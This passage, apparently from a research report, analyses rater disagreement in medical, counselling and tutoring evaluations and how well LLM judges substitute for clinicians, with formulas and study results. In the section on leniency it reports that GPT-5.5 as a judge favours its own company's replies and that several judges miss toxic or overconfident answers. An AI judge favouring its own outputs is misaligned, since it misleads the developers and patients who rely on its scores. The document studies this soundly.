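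The same factor, $(1-2e)^2$, applies when a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from two answers of nearly equal quality, because errors multiply the slope between rewards and choice probabilities by $1-2e$. If each answer wins half the time, this factor is also the kappa between two raters with that error rate. When one label is much more common than the other, the factor is smaller than $(1-2e)^2$ but still equals kappa. If all the disagreement were error, one HealthBench mark, with a kappa of about 0.36, would therefore be worth a little over a third of a perfect label.

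This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If every physician overrates long answers, adding a second and third physician or another 2,000 pairs won't correct the error. The developer's estimate would become more precise but stay biased toward long answers. Ratings by the same person can also share an error, so 3,000 ratings from three physicians are likely to be less informative than 3,000 from 100 physicians.

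It also assumes that new items are free. Preparing a realistic case can take longer than rating it, and then it makes sense to get more ratings from each one. Let an item cost $c$ to prepare and $r$ per rating, and let $\rho$ be the reliability of one rating. Dividing the Spearman-Brown reliability of $k$ averaged ratings by the item's total cost, $c + kr$, and finding the maximum gives

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c}{r} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

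With $\rho$ at 0.25, three raters per item is best if preparing an item costs three times as much as one rating. If preparation costs a tenth as much as a rating, the formula gives less than one, so a single rater is enough.

### Why some overlap is worth paying for

The developer with one rating on every pair needs the raters' error rate to make the correction, but can't determine it from those ratings alone. Suppose physicians choose the new model's answer in 60% of pairs. If they err 25% of the time, the new answer is truly better in 70% of pairs, but if they err 10% of the time, it is better in 62.5%.

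A second rating on some of the pairs does. Two raters with the same independent error rate agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 62.5% implies an error rate of 25%. With 300 pairs rated twice, the agreement rate has a sampling error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the error rate could be anywhere from 20% to 31%, an imprecise estimate but far better than none.

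Two raters can't show which of them makes more mistakes. Three can, if they share enough items and err independently. For raters A, B and C, let $c_{AB}$ be twice the agreement rate of A and B, minus 1. Then

$$(1-2e_A)^2 = \frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}$$

If raters A and B agree 70% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, their error rates are about 13% for A, 23% for B and 28% for C. Statistical models of individual raters extend this calculation to datasets in which most pairs of raters share few items.

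Overlap also helps reveal systematic disagreement. A developer who assigns items at random can detect that one rater is stricter overall by comparing averages, even without shared items. But the regular split between two of the psychiatrists over boundaries is visible only because both rated the same replies. One weakness of the formulas above is that they would count this settled difference of opinion as error.

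Partial overlap provides most of these benefits with little loss. The developer could spend the 3,000 ratings on 2,700 pairs, with two ratings on a random 300 of them and one on each of the rest. The 2,400 pairs with one rating are worth 600 perfect labels. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.40, so the other 300 pairs are worth 120. The total is 720, which is 4% less than the 750 from rating 3,000 pairs once each, and the repeated ratings let the developer estimate the error rate.

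The pairs of raters should rotate so that each rater can be compared with many colleagues. With 20 raters, each would contribute about 30 ratings to the shared items. If the same two people always rated together, a habit they shared would look like accuracy.

### Choosing which items to rate again

A random sample is the right choice for measuring reliability, but a developer who wants better labels may prefer to collect extra ratings on doubtful items. These items are hard to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas's best predictor of disagreement in HealthBench scored 0.58, little better than guessing. They cite a score of 0.78 for predicting disagreement about diabetic eye disease, where specialists grade standardised images. Difficulty may be easier to see in an image than in an open-ended answer.

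Buying extra ratings after raters disagree works better than trying to predict where they will. The developer collects two ratings on every pair and buys a third only when they differ. The result is the same as a majority of three, since two matching votes already settle it. With a 25% error rate, 37.5% of pairs need the third rating, so each pair takes 2.375 ratings on average and the budget covers 1,263 pairs. Those pairs are worth about 597 perfect labels, much better than the 473 from rating every pair three times, but still below the 750 from rating every pair once.

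Paying a third physician only when the first two disagree would save about a quarter of the cost of always using three, if physicians split as often as they do in HealthBench. But the third vote would be wasted on some of those splits. Graders disagreed on 35.3% of HealthBench cases whose prompts physicians had labelled as lacking enough context, compared with 25.8% of those with enough. When context is missing, a third physician would have to guess at the same facts as the first two, so the developer might do better to pay someone to add those facts to the prompt.

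Collecting extra ratings only on disputed items can also distort the agreement figures, because raters will look less reliable than they are on ordinary items. The developer should therefore keep the disputed items separate from the random overlap.

### Buying agreement through adjudication

Instead of a third vote, a developer can pay for adjudication, either by discussion or by another expert's ruling. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 Chinese clinicians shared the work of writing a medical test. Two set the scope and the rules, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three clinicians checked the evidence, and two independent reviewers ruled on disputed criteria. Physicians with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion could not take part in the final ruling on it.

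A ruling is most useful when the adjudicator is more accurate than the raters. If she is right 90% of the time and rules only on the 37.5% of pairs on which the first two raters disagree, the final labels will also be right 90% of the time. If her ruling costs the same as an ordinary rating, the 1,263 pairs are worth about 808 perfect labels, compared with 750 from single ratings. The advantage over single ratings disappears once a ruling costs about one and a half times as much as a rating. Even at that price, having her do all the rating would be better, so adjudication makes sense mainly when the best experts don't have time to do that.

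*MedRealMM* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, reaches agreement by repeated revision. A language model drafts a rubric from a real physician's reply to a patient. Physicians then list missing criteria, wrong weights and other faults, and a model revises the rubric. The process ends when the physicians request no further changes. This could mean they are convinced, or that they no longer think their remaining objections are worth another round.

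HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, shows what developers gain and lose by settling on one standard. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it contains 525 cases in which a model must answer a clinician's professional query, and each answer is marked against a rubric that physicians developed for that case. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes the method as "multi-level physician scoring", which suggests that physicians reviewed each other's work in stages. About a third of the cases come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

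It makes sense to concentrate expert review on a small, difficult set that developers will use many times. But the final rubric is a single standard, and the score doesn't show whether all the physicians supported that standard or a reviewer overruled one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas object that a single label can make a model look wrong when it agrees with a minority of the physicians. They would keep the full distribution of physicians' judgments alongside the label.

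The human comparison on HealthBench Professional has the same problem. The Decoder reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. The physicians presumably lost some marks for omissions, but they may have lost others for defensible views that the rubric's writers didn't share. Readers would need the dissenting judgments to separate the two. OpenAI also built the test on which its own product won.

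Agreement on a criterion also doesn't ensure that the criteria cover what matters. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted one medical error into each of a set of model answers and checked whether the rubrics scored the original higher. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599. HealthBench Professional's did little better than chance, probably in part because they average only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench. Most often, the error didn't change the score.

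The reviewing clinicians all agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, yet the rubrics were among the least likely to catch these errors. The errors were artificial, and nobody had verified that the original answers were correct, so the rubrics may perform differently on natural mistakes. The results still suggest that a developer with a few physician hours left might gain more from using them to write new criteria than to discuss the existing ones further.

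### Rubrics that clinicians write once

A rubric can score every later answer to the same case, while a rating applies to only one answer. Shah and colleagues tested how much clinician time this saves. Their employer, Canvas Medical, makes Hyperscribe, the note-writing software they tested, and paid for the clinicians' work. Several of the clinicians who wrote rubrics are co-authors.

Twenty clinicians wrote the 1,646 rubrics in the final dataset, two for each of 823 cases. Real consultations with 168 patients provided 736 of the cases, and the other 87 were synthetic. Every rubric had passed validation, which required that, over three scoring runs, the lowest score for the note its author considered best exceed the highest score for the note its author considered worst.

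Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, about seven per case. The paper reports that 3,060 passed in one place and 3,108 in another, so nearly half failed. Some failures probably came from unclear criteria. Others may have come from notes that barely differed, since one clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". If so, the rule for passing favours cases where the choice is easy.

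The rule also weakens one of the main results, a median gap of 82.9% between the scores of the best and worst notes, which Shah and colleagues report as evidence that the rubrics capture clinicians' judgments. A rubric had to separate those two notes to enter the dataset, so some gap was guaranteed. A better test would be whether each rubric gives its highest score to the note its author prefers in a new set.

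Reusing the clinicians' rubrics greatly reduced the cost of each score. The clinicians spent 919 hours, worth $91,900 at the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues use. The researchers then scored seven versions of Hyperscribe, producing more than 216,000 scores. About two-thirds of these probably came from the clinicians' rubrics, so the clinicians' time cost roughly 64 cents for each of those scores.

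The researchers also had o3, an OpenAI model, write one rubric per case for about $0.02 each. They claim this is about a thousand times cheaper than using clinicians, whose accepted rubrics cost $29.50 each. The clinicians' figure rises to about $56 if the cost is spread over only the 1,646 rubrics in the final dataset, and it would be higher still at Mercor's rates for physicians. The price difference is real and may be understated, but it matters only if o3's rubrics do the same job as the clinicians'.

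To check this, Shah and colleagues used each rubric to rank ten notes per case and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of note pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means the rankings put 71% of pairs in the same order.

| Rubrics compared | Median tau, first four versions | Median tau, last three versions |
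|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| A clinician's and the model's | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This is partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less than before. Median scores for the notes had risen from about 84% to 95%, and nearly equal notes are harder to rank.

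Shah and colleagues also attribute the rise in agreement to improvement in the model's rubrics, but the paper describes only one set of 823 rubrics, which o3 seems to have written once for all seven versions. If so, the rubrics can't have improved, and the rise must come from the change in the notes.

The method also builds in some agreement. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and another on not repeating the patient's chart, and the median clinician's rubric had only five criteria. Clinicians could also start from a pre-filled rubric, and the same language model applied all the rubrics. Two rubrics could therefore produce similar rankings even if the clinicians who wrote them disagreed about what makes a good note.

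Nearly half the clinicians' rubrics failed the test, which was never applied to the model's rubrics. Testing the model's rubrics too would have cost little, because the clinicians had already named the best and worst notes for every case.

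## Replacing experts with lay raters or language models

Shah and colleagues tested o3's rubrics by checking whether they agreed with a clinician's rubrics as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Researchers use the same test when lay people or LLM judges replace experts in rating answers directly.

### What a substitute has to match

A lay rater or language model can't agree with every expert, because experts disagree among themselves. If two physicians give the same rating 80% of the time, a substitute that agrees with a physician 80% of the time may be as good as a third physician. But the two figures are comparable only if they use the same items and the same kind of reference, and often they don't.

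Suppose one expert's ratings have a reliability of $\rho$ and the rest of their variance is error that other experts don't share. Two experts' ratings then correlate at about $\rho$. If researchers compare a further expert with the mean of $k$ colleagues, the colleagues' errors partly cancel and the correlation rises to

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}}$$

A judge that made no errors at all would correlate with a single expert at $\sqrt{\rho}$, because only the expert's errors would separate them.

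| Two experts with each other | A further expert with the mean of three | An error-free judge with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Studies sometimes compare the judge with the experts' averaged or agreed rating but compare the experts only with each other, in pairs. If the experts correlate at 0.50 with each other, a judge that correlates at 0.61 with the mean of three experts appears to outperform them, but a typical fourth expert would also reach 0.61 against that mean.

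On some tasks, the judge that Buckley and colleagues trained agreed with physicians more than the physicians agreed with each other, although the paper describes physicians' agreement as an upper bound for a judge. This may be because a judge trained on many physicians' ratings learns what those ratings have in common.

When experts agree poorly, a judge can easily agree with them as well as they agree with each other. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies had a single-rater reliability of 0.27. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.27 with each psychiatrist's ratings would match that level of agreement, but its scores would account for only about 7% of the variation in any one psychiatrist's ratings.

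The choice of reference can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes one in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. It is easy to agree with at least one expert by chance. If three experts answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, a fourth coin would match at least one of them 87.5% of the time and the majority 50% of the time. The 83% alone is therefore little evidence of skill, although the similar figures don't prove that the judge was guessing, because chance rates depend on the number of experts and categories.

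Researchers also need to make the comparison separately for each criterion and check which way the errors go, because averaging many answers doesn't remove errors that go in the same direction.

### What lay people can judge

Forum votes allow a rough comparison between popular and professional opinion. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from CounselChat, a website where therapists answer anonymous questions about mental health. For each question, it used the therapist's answer with the most votes and answers from three language models. One hundred mental health professionals then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, with five professionals rating each answer.

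Professionals rated the therapists' popular answers lowest for overall quality, with an average of 2.60 out of 5, compared with 3.26 to 4.29 for the models' answers. They also rated the therapists' answers as more toxic, a category that included dismissive and stigmatising language, with an average of 2.56 compared with at most 1.78 for the models. In about 17% of their verdicts on the therapists' answers, the professionals judged that the answer gave advice that needs a clinician's individual assessment, compared with 7% to 14% for the models.

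Votes are a crude measure of lay judgment. Some voters may have been therapists, and older answers may have had longer to collect votes. The voters compared the therapists' answers only with each other, so we can't tell from the votes whether they would have preferred those answers to the models'. Still, the result shows that the most popular answer available can have faults that professionals consider serious.

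Readers without training can tell whether a reply is clear, answers their question and feels kind, but they are poorly equipped to notice what is missing or wrong. A reply about chest pain that omits the signs of an emergency can read as smoothly as one that lists them, and a wrong dose looks much like the right one. CounselBench cites earlier research that found people often struggle to tell whether online mental health information is accurate.

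Even physicians find omissions hard to judge. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians marked the same answers against the same criteria. The cases with the lowest agreement often involved plausible answers that only implied an emergency threshold, a medication limit or a follow-up plan. A lay rater would probably give such an answer full marks.

Lay raters may not be able to replace professionals even for judging empathy. In CounselBench, the professionals' empathy ratings differed significantly with their years of experience, so training may change what a rater recognises as empathetic. Asking a user whether she felt understood is still useful, but her answer measures something different from a professional's rating.

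Patients and students also know things that experts have to guess. The user who feels hopeless knows whether she has anyone to confide in, which the psychiatrists had no way of knowing. Teachers could not agree on whether elementary learners of English would understand the feedback. Developers could settle much of this by showing the feedback to such learners and asking them what it means.

Students are less reliable judges of whether a tutor has taught them anything. In Google's comparison of AI tutors, educators who played students missed a difference that experts saw when they read the conversations. The educators were only imagining a student's position, and real students who want to finish their homework might have an even stronger preference for a tutor that gives answers. A student can report that a hint made sense, but the developer has to test her to find out whether she can solve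 the next problem alone.

### How closely LLM judges match clinicians

Medical researchers have taken up LLM judges quickly. Li and colleagues found 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of these 134 studies.

The review's figures on agreement with experts come from far fewer studies. In 13 of them, judges and experts agreed on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Ten reported Cohen's kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. Thirteen reported correlations, with a median of 0.69 and a minimum of 0.40. These medians don't show whether a judge could replace an expert, because that depends on how well the experts in each study agreed with one another.

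Judges generally did better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. A judge that checked 13,290 statements in summaries of hospital stays agreed with experts 89% of the time. Correlations were lowest for open-ended counselling and for ratings of clinical text on several qualities at once. Raw agreement could also be much higher than kappa. In one study, a judge agreed with experts on 80% of items but had a kappa of only 0.59 because one rating was much more common than the others.

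The review cites CounselBench for its 73% figure for counselling and attributes the low figure to subjective rubrics, but the number appears to come from a spot check of a simpler task. GPT-4.1 labelled whether answers had a specific fault, such as recommending a particular medication, and one professional agreed with 72.9% of 96 labels. CounselBench reports much worse results for judges rating the quality or safety of counselling.

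A judge's agreement with experts can also fall sharply when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts. A developer who validates a judge on ordinary answers can't assume that it will detect unusual errors.

ClinConsensus reports a much larger test than most. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly senior physicians. Each group made 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The answers came from 11 language models responding to 250 cases. The researchers used macro F1 to measure agreement.

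| Judge | Macro F1 with the first group | Macro F1 with the second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two physician groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.772 across the 11 models, so GPT-5.1's average of 0.759 came close. But GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. GPT-5.1 must have rejected at least 28% of the criteria that the first group considered met.

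Whether this strictness matters depends on how developers use the scores. GPT-5.1 and the trained judge agreed on two of the top three models and four of the top five, so a developer who only wanted to choose a model could probably use either. But one who required each answer to meet a minimum number of criteria would reject many answers that physicians would accept.

The trained judge agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other, but its test was probably easier than it looks. Physicians had marked answers from 23 models to the same 250 cases, and the researchers trained the judge on 12 models' answers and tested it on the other 11. The judge had therefore probably seen the test cases and criteria during training, with different answers. Some of its advantage could come from learning which criteria physicians usually mark as met, which wouldn't help with new cases.

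### Leniency and missed harms

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether language model judges notice overconfident medical advice. He removed the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four language models reply. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, asked a question or expressed suitable uncertainty. The same four models then acted as judges. Two independent clinicians marked 50 of the 200 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts.

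| Rater | Replies passed | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | 0.47 | – |
| Stricter clinician | 52% | – | 0.47 |

All four judges passed more replies than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 disagreed with that clinician on 18 replies and was more lenient on 17 of them. Grok did much better. It agreed with each clinician about as well as they agreed with each other, and its pass rate fell between theirs, so in this sample it behaved like a third clinician. Its kappa was 0.55, but with only 50 replies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.77.

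The four judges were too lenient even when they all agreed. The stricter clinician failed about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four passed. Adding judges helps little if they all overlook the same problem.

Some of the judges' apparent leniency may come from how Afrasyab cut the messages. In 38 of the 50 items, the message broke off in the middle of a word. The judges passed 74% of the replies to these messages on average, and the stricter clinician passed 42%. For the other 12 items, where the shortened message was grammatically complete, the judges passed 79% and the clinician 83%. The clinician may have expected the model to notice that a message had broken off, which is slightly different from noticing that medical information is missing.

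Afrasyab also found signs that judges favour their own companies' models. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other judges passed 70% of them on average. About 11 points of that 16-point gap remained after he allowed for GPT-5.5's general leniency. GPT-5.5's replies ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge, but third when only the other companies' judges scored them. Buckley and colleagues tested three judges on four other medical tasks and found no systematic self-preference, so the problem may not be general.

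*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges also overrated empathy. The study compared four judges with three psychiatrically trained experts on replies to 1,000 counselling messages. Each message had nine replies from language models and one from a person. The judges' empathy scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale. Their safety scores were only 0.12 to 0.25 points higher, but the experts' average for safety was already about 4.7, which left little room for inflation.

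The judges ranked the nine models much as the experts did for guidance and informativeness, with consistency ICCs from 0.85 to 0.95. For safety, the ICCs ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. The models' average safety scores differed by only half a point, and a narrow range lowers the ICC. But range can't fully explain the judges' low ICCs, because relevance and understanding had almost the same range and very different ICCs. GPT-4o's ICC was 0.53 for relevance and 0.82 for understanding, and o4-mini's was 0.34 and 0.87.

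These ICCs describe each model's average over about 1,000 replies, so they measure how well a judge ranks models. Preference data depend on single replies, where the errors were much larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's relevance scores averaged 0.05 points higher than the human ratings, but the mean squared difference was 1.0, so a typical score was off by about one point.

Correcting a judge's average can't remove these individual errors. GPT-4o's empathy scores had a mean squared error of 1.39 and an average excess of 0.82. Subtracting the excess from every score would leave

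$$1.39 - 0.82^2 \approx 0.72$$

The remaining error on a typical reply would be the square root of that, about 0.85 points.

Some of this error may come from the experts. Badawi and colleagues report that an expert spent 5 to 10 minutes on each conversation and gave seven ratings to each of ten replies. That is one rating every four to nine seconds, including the time to read the replies. The reported total of 80 to 170 hours matches one reading of each conversation, so most replies probably had only one human rater.

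CounselBench suggests that language models can miss differences in toxicity that professionals see, which is a more serious problem than inflated scores. Language models rated the same answers as the professionals, using the same criteria. Most gave higher scores, often near-perfect ones for factual consistency. All of them gave the lowest toxicity scores to answers from every source, including the therapists' answers, which the professionals had found much more toxic than the model-written ones. A developer can correct for a lenient judge that still scores harmful answers lower than harmless ones, but not for one whose scores don't distinguish them.

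Li and colleagues also asked CounselBench's judges to extract toxic sentences, factual errors and medical advice, and compared the results with sentences that at least two of the five professionals had flagged. Most judges found none of the toxic or factually incorrect sentences, and some found a limited amount of the medical advice. Three of the five professionals may have seen nothing wrong with a flagged sentence, so another professional would also miss some of these sentences. A fair comparison would be with a sixth professional working alone, who would presumably find some of them.

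Another of their findings is less persuasive. The judges consistently ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the professionals ranked it below. But the professionals' averages were 3.26 and 3.28, so they barely distinguished the two.

LLM judges are sometimes stricter than physicians, as GPT-5.1 was in ClinConsensus. In the tests by Buckley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 awarded an average of 71% of the available marks to answers to published diagnostic puzzles, while physicians awarded 88%. For diagnoses in emergency cases, it awarded 82% and physicians awarded 78%. Both tasks used the same five-point scale, so the scale's wording can't explain why Claude was stricter on one and more lenient on the other. Developers have to measure a judge's bias on the particular task.

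### PrecepTron, a judge trained on a few cases

Buckley and colleagues tried to bring a judge closer to physicians by training it on their scores. They compiled GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset in which the 9,217 scores from 11 physicians cover 5,250 pairings of an answer with a rubric. Clinicians wrote some of the answers and nine AI models wrote the others. The researchers used five tasks to test judges:

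- **NEJM cases:** listing possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.
- **Landmark cases:** explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis, marked out of 19.
- **Grey Matters:** deciding how to manage a patient.
- **NEJM Healer:** writing a consultation note, marked out of 10.
- **Emergency cases:** diagnosing real patients from a hospital emergency department.

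They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and called the result PrecepTron. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, with a separate set for each rubric. Given a case, an answer and the rubric, the model was trained to match the physicians' score.

The training data covered only 2 to 46 cases per task, though each case could have many answers. The Landmark training data, for example, had 93 scored answers from two cases. High scores were so common on some tasks that a model could do well by rarely giving a low one. The researchers therefore repeated examples from the less common score ranges up to five times. Without this step, agreement on the Healer notes barely changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

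The table gives the percentage of scores that agreed, with a weighted kappa in brackets.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Best agreement among three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases | 92% (0.68) | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 87% (0.65), GPT-5 |
| Landmark cases | 67% (0.92) | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 68% (0.80), Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Grey Matters | 95% (0.90) | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 84% (0.88), Claude Opus 4.6 |
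| NEJM Healer | 77% (0.83) | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 82% (0.81), Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Emergency cases | 88% (0.66) | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 91% (0.77), Claude Opus 4.6 |

PrecepTron's percentage agreement matched or exceeded the physicians' on three tasks. It was lower than theirs on the Landmark cases and 15 points lower on Grey Matters. The test data for those two tasks contained many answers but covered only four Landmark cases and three Grey Matters cases, so results on other cases could differ considerably.

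The percentages are generous because they count near misses as agreement. For the NEJM and emergency cases, two scores agree if they are within one point on a scale from 0 to 5. For the other tasks, they can differ by up to 10% of the maximum score. Physicians gave the NEJM answers an average of about 4.4, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 would agree with them at least roughly three-quarters of the time, even though its kappa would be zero.

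PrecepTron did less well when agreement was measured by kappa. It exceeded the physicians only on the NEJM cases, by 0.71 to 0.68, and even that difference may come from the scores used as the reference. Buckley and colleagues compared PrecepTron with an agreed or averaged score where there was one, but compared physicians with each other individually. If the reliability between two physicians is 0.68, a third physician's scores would correlate with their average at about 0.74. PrecepTron therefore looks roughly as good as another physician on these cases, and probably no better.

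Training also had mixed effects on the emergency cases, where agreement rose from 87% to 91% but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The kappa of 0.80 for the Healer notes comes from one training run, but the average over three runs was 0.72.

None of the three leading models matched physicians' agreement on every task. GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians on 30% and 28% of the Landmark answers, compared with 61% for PrecepTron. But Claude had a higher kappa than PrecepTron on every other task except the NEJM cases. PrecepTron's clearest practical advantage is that a hospital can run it on a single graphics processor without sending patients' records to an outside company.

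Buckley and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement by changing the prompt. They first added five answers with physicians' scores as examples. Then they used GEPA, a program that tries different prompts and keeps the one whose scores come closest to the physicians'. Neither method helped consistently. The examples lowered agreement on the Healer notes from 76% to 67%, and GEPA lowered it on Grey Matters from 72% to 63%. They tested both methods only on Qwen3-32B, so better prompts might still help a stronger model.

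When PrecepTron rescored the answers from five published studies, it reproduced their main findings. This is useful evidence that it learned how the original physicians scored, but it doesn't independently confirm that they were right, because PrecepTron learned from scores in the same body of research. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it copies each panel's preferences and biases.

One example suggests how such an error could pass from physicians to the judge. GPT-5 received only the beginning of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. It suggested an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation, atrial fibrillation alone, or atrial flutter. Her actual diagnosis was an abnormal passage between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, caused by an earlier procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron gave the list a 5, which is supposed to mean that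 the list includes the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest it may reflect lenient scoring by the physicians.

The same copying could help researchers study disagreement. They could train one judge on generalists' scores and another on specialists', then see whether a study's conclusions change with the judge. Training a separate judge on each of the three psychiatrists' scores would preserve the difference between a psychiatrist who requires a reply to say that it comes from an AI and one who doesn't, which a single judge trained on all their scores would hide.

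### Judges of teaching

Checks on LLM raters in tutoring research have often been small. Niousha and colleagues checked theirs on 20 interactions, and Thomas and colleagues on ten transcripts. Neither check shows whether a model can replace a teacher, because neither compared the model's agreement with practising teachers to the teachers' agreement with one another.

Results from medical education are mixed. The review by Li and colleagues describes a judge based on GPT-4 whose scores for how well someone had gathered information from a patient correlated with experts' at 0.92. This task resembles a checklist, since the judge mainly has to identify which questions the person asked. Another system, ExaminerGPT, marked leniently until researchers told it to be stricter. A stricter prompt can lower the average mark without ensuring that the judge deducts marks from the answers that deserve it.

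The earlier results on teachers suggest that substitution is most plausible for specific questions, such as whether a tutor had located the mistake. People agreed fairly well on MRBench's questions of this kind, so researchers could test a judge against a clear standard. For broad ratings of quality, a single tutor's reliability was only about 0.4, so a judge that matched one tutor would be a poor replacement for the average of six tutors.

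Choosing between two good replies is harder still. The tutoring reward model that Petukhova and Kochmar tested did noticeably worse when the replies were close in quality. A fair test of a judge would therefore need pairs like the two replies to Jason's problem, with several teachers rating each pair so that researchers could separate the judge's mistakes from teachers' real disagreements about how much help to give.

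### When matching the experts is enough

An LLM judge can reasonably replace an additional expert when experts agree well on the criterion, the judge agrees with them equally well on similar answers, and its errors don't mostly go in one direction. LLM judges are best suited to questions about what plainly happened in a text. For example, two physicians agreed almost perfectly on whether an AI doctor gave in to a patient's demand, so a judge that agreed with them equally well would have met a high standard.

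The requirements are looser if a developer only wants to rank several models, because a judge that is equally strict with every model can still put them in the right order. This fails if the judge favours one company's answers or misses a fault that appears more often in one model's answers than in the others'.

Matching the experts isn't enough where they disagree about standards. A judge could agree with psychiatrists A and C on boundaries as well as they agree with each other, but a developer who used it to label preference data would still be choosing a standard for disclosure. The developer should make that choice openly, preferably in the rubric, instead of leaving it to the judge.

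High agreement with experts also doesn't show that a judge catches rare but serious failures. If 5% of replies are dangerous and a judge passes every reply, it agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time but finds none of the dangerous ones. Developers need to know how many of the dangerous replies the judge finds, and CounselBench's results give little reason to trust current methods to find them unsupervised.

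Developers can also combine a judge with experts instead of choosing between them. Suppose clinicians rate $n$ randomly chosen answers and the judge rates those and a very large number of others. The developer starts with the clinicians' average, $\bar Y_n$, and adjusts it according to whether the judge scored the clinicians' sample higher or lower than the full set:

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_n)$$

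Here $\bar J_n$ and $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's averages on the sample and on all the answers. A judge that is too lenient inflates both averages equally, so the leniency cancels. With the best choice of the weight $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the clinicians' ratings and $r$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and theirs. The $n$ clinician ratings are therefore worth $n/(1-r^2)$ ratings without the judge.

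Adding a language model's verdicts to expert ratings helps little unless they correlate strongly with the expert's. The counts that Afrasyab reports imply a correlation with the stricter clinician's verdicts of about 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and 0.58 for Grok. Fifty ratings from that clinician would be as informative as about 57 if combined with GPT-5.5's verdicts and 75 if combined with Grok's, however many replies the models marked. With a correlation of 0.90, they would be as informative as about 263.

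Even this approach needs a sample of expert ratings for each new task. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 scored answers that range from poor to good, with at least two physicians rating each answer. A sample of that size can reveal a bad judge, but it can't establish that a judge is as good as a clinician, as the wide interval around Grok's kappa shows. The developer also needs new expert ratings as the policy changes, because training may produce answers unlike those on which the judge did well.

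## How rater disagreement changes a reward model

Some labels from physicians, teachers or an LLM judge will be mistakes, and others will reflect one expert's standard. The effect on a reward model depends on the pattern of disagreement as well as the amount. Random mistakes mostly make the model less confident, but a consistent difference in standards can lead it to favour answers that a large minority of experts consider dangerous.

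### From disagreement to a flip rate

Researchers usually describe label noise with a flip rate, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the intended one. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), a theoretical paper on direct preference optimisation (DPO) with noisy labels, assumes that the developer knows this rate. In practice, it suggests cross-validation: trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

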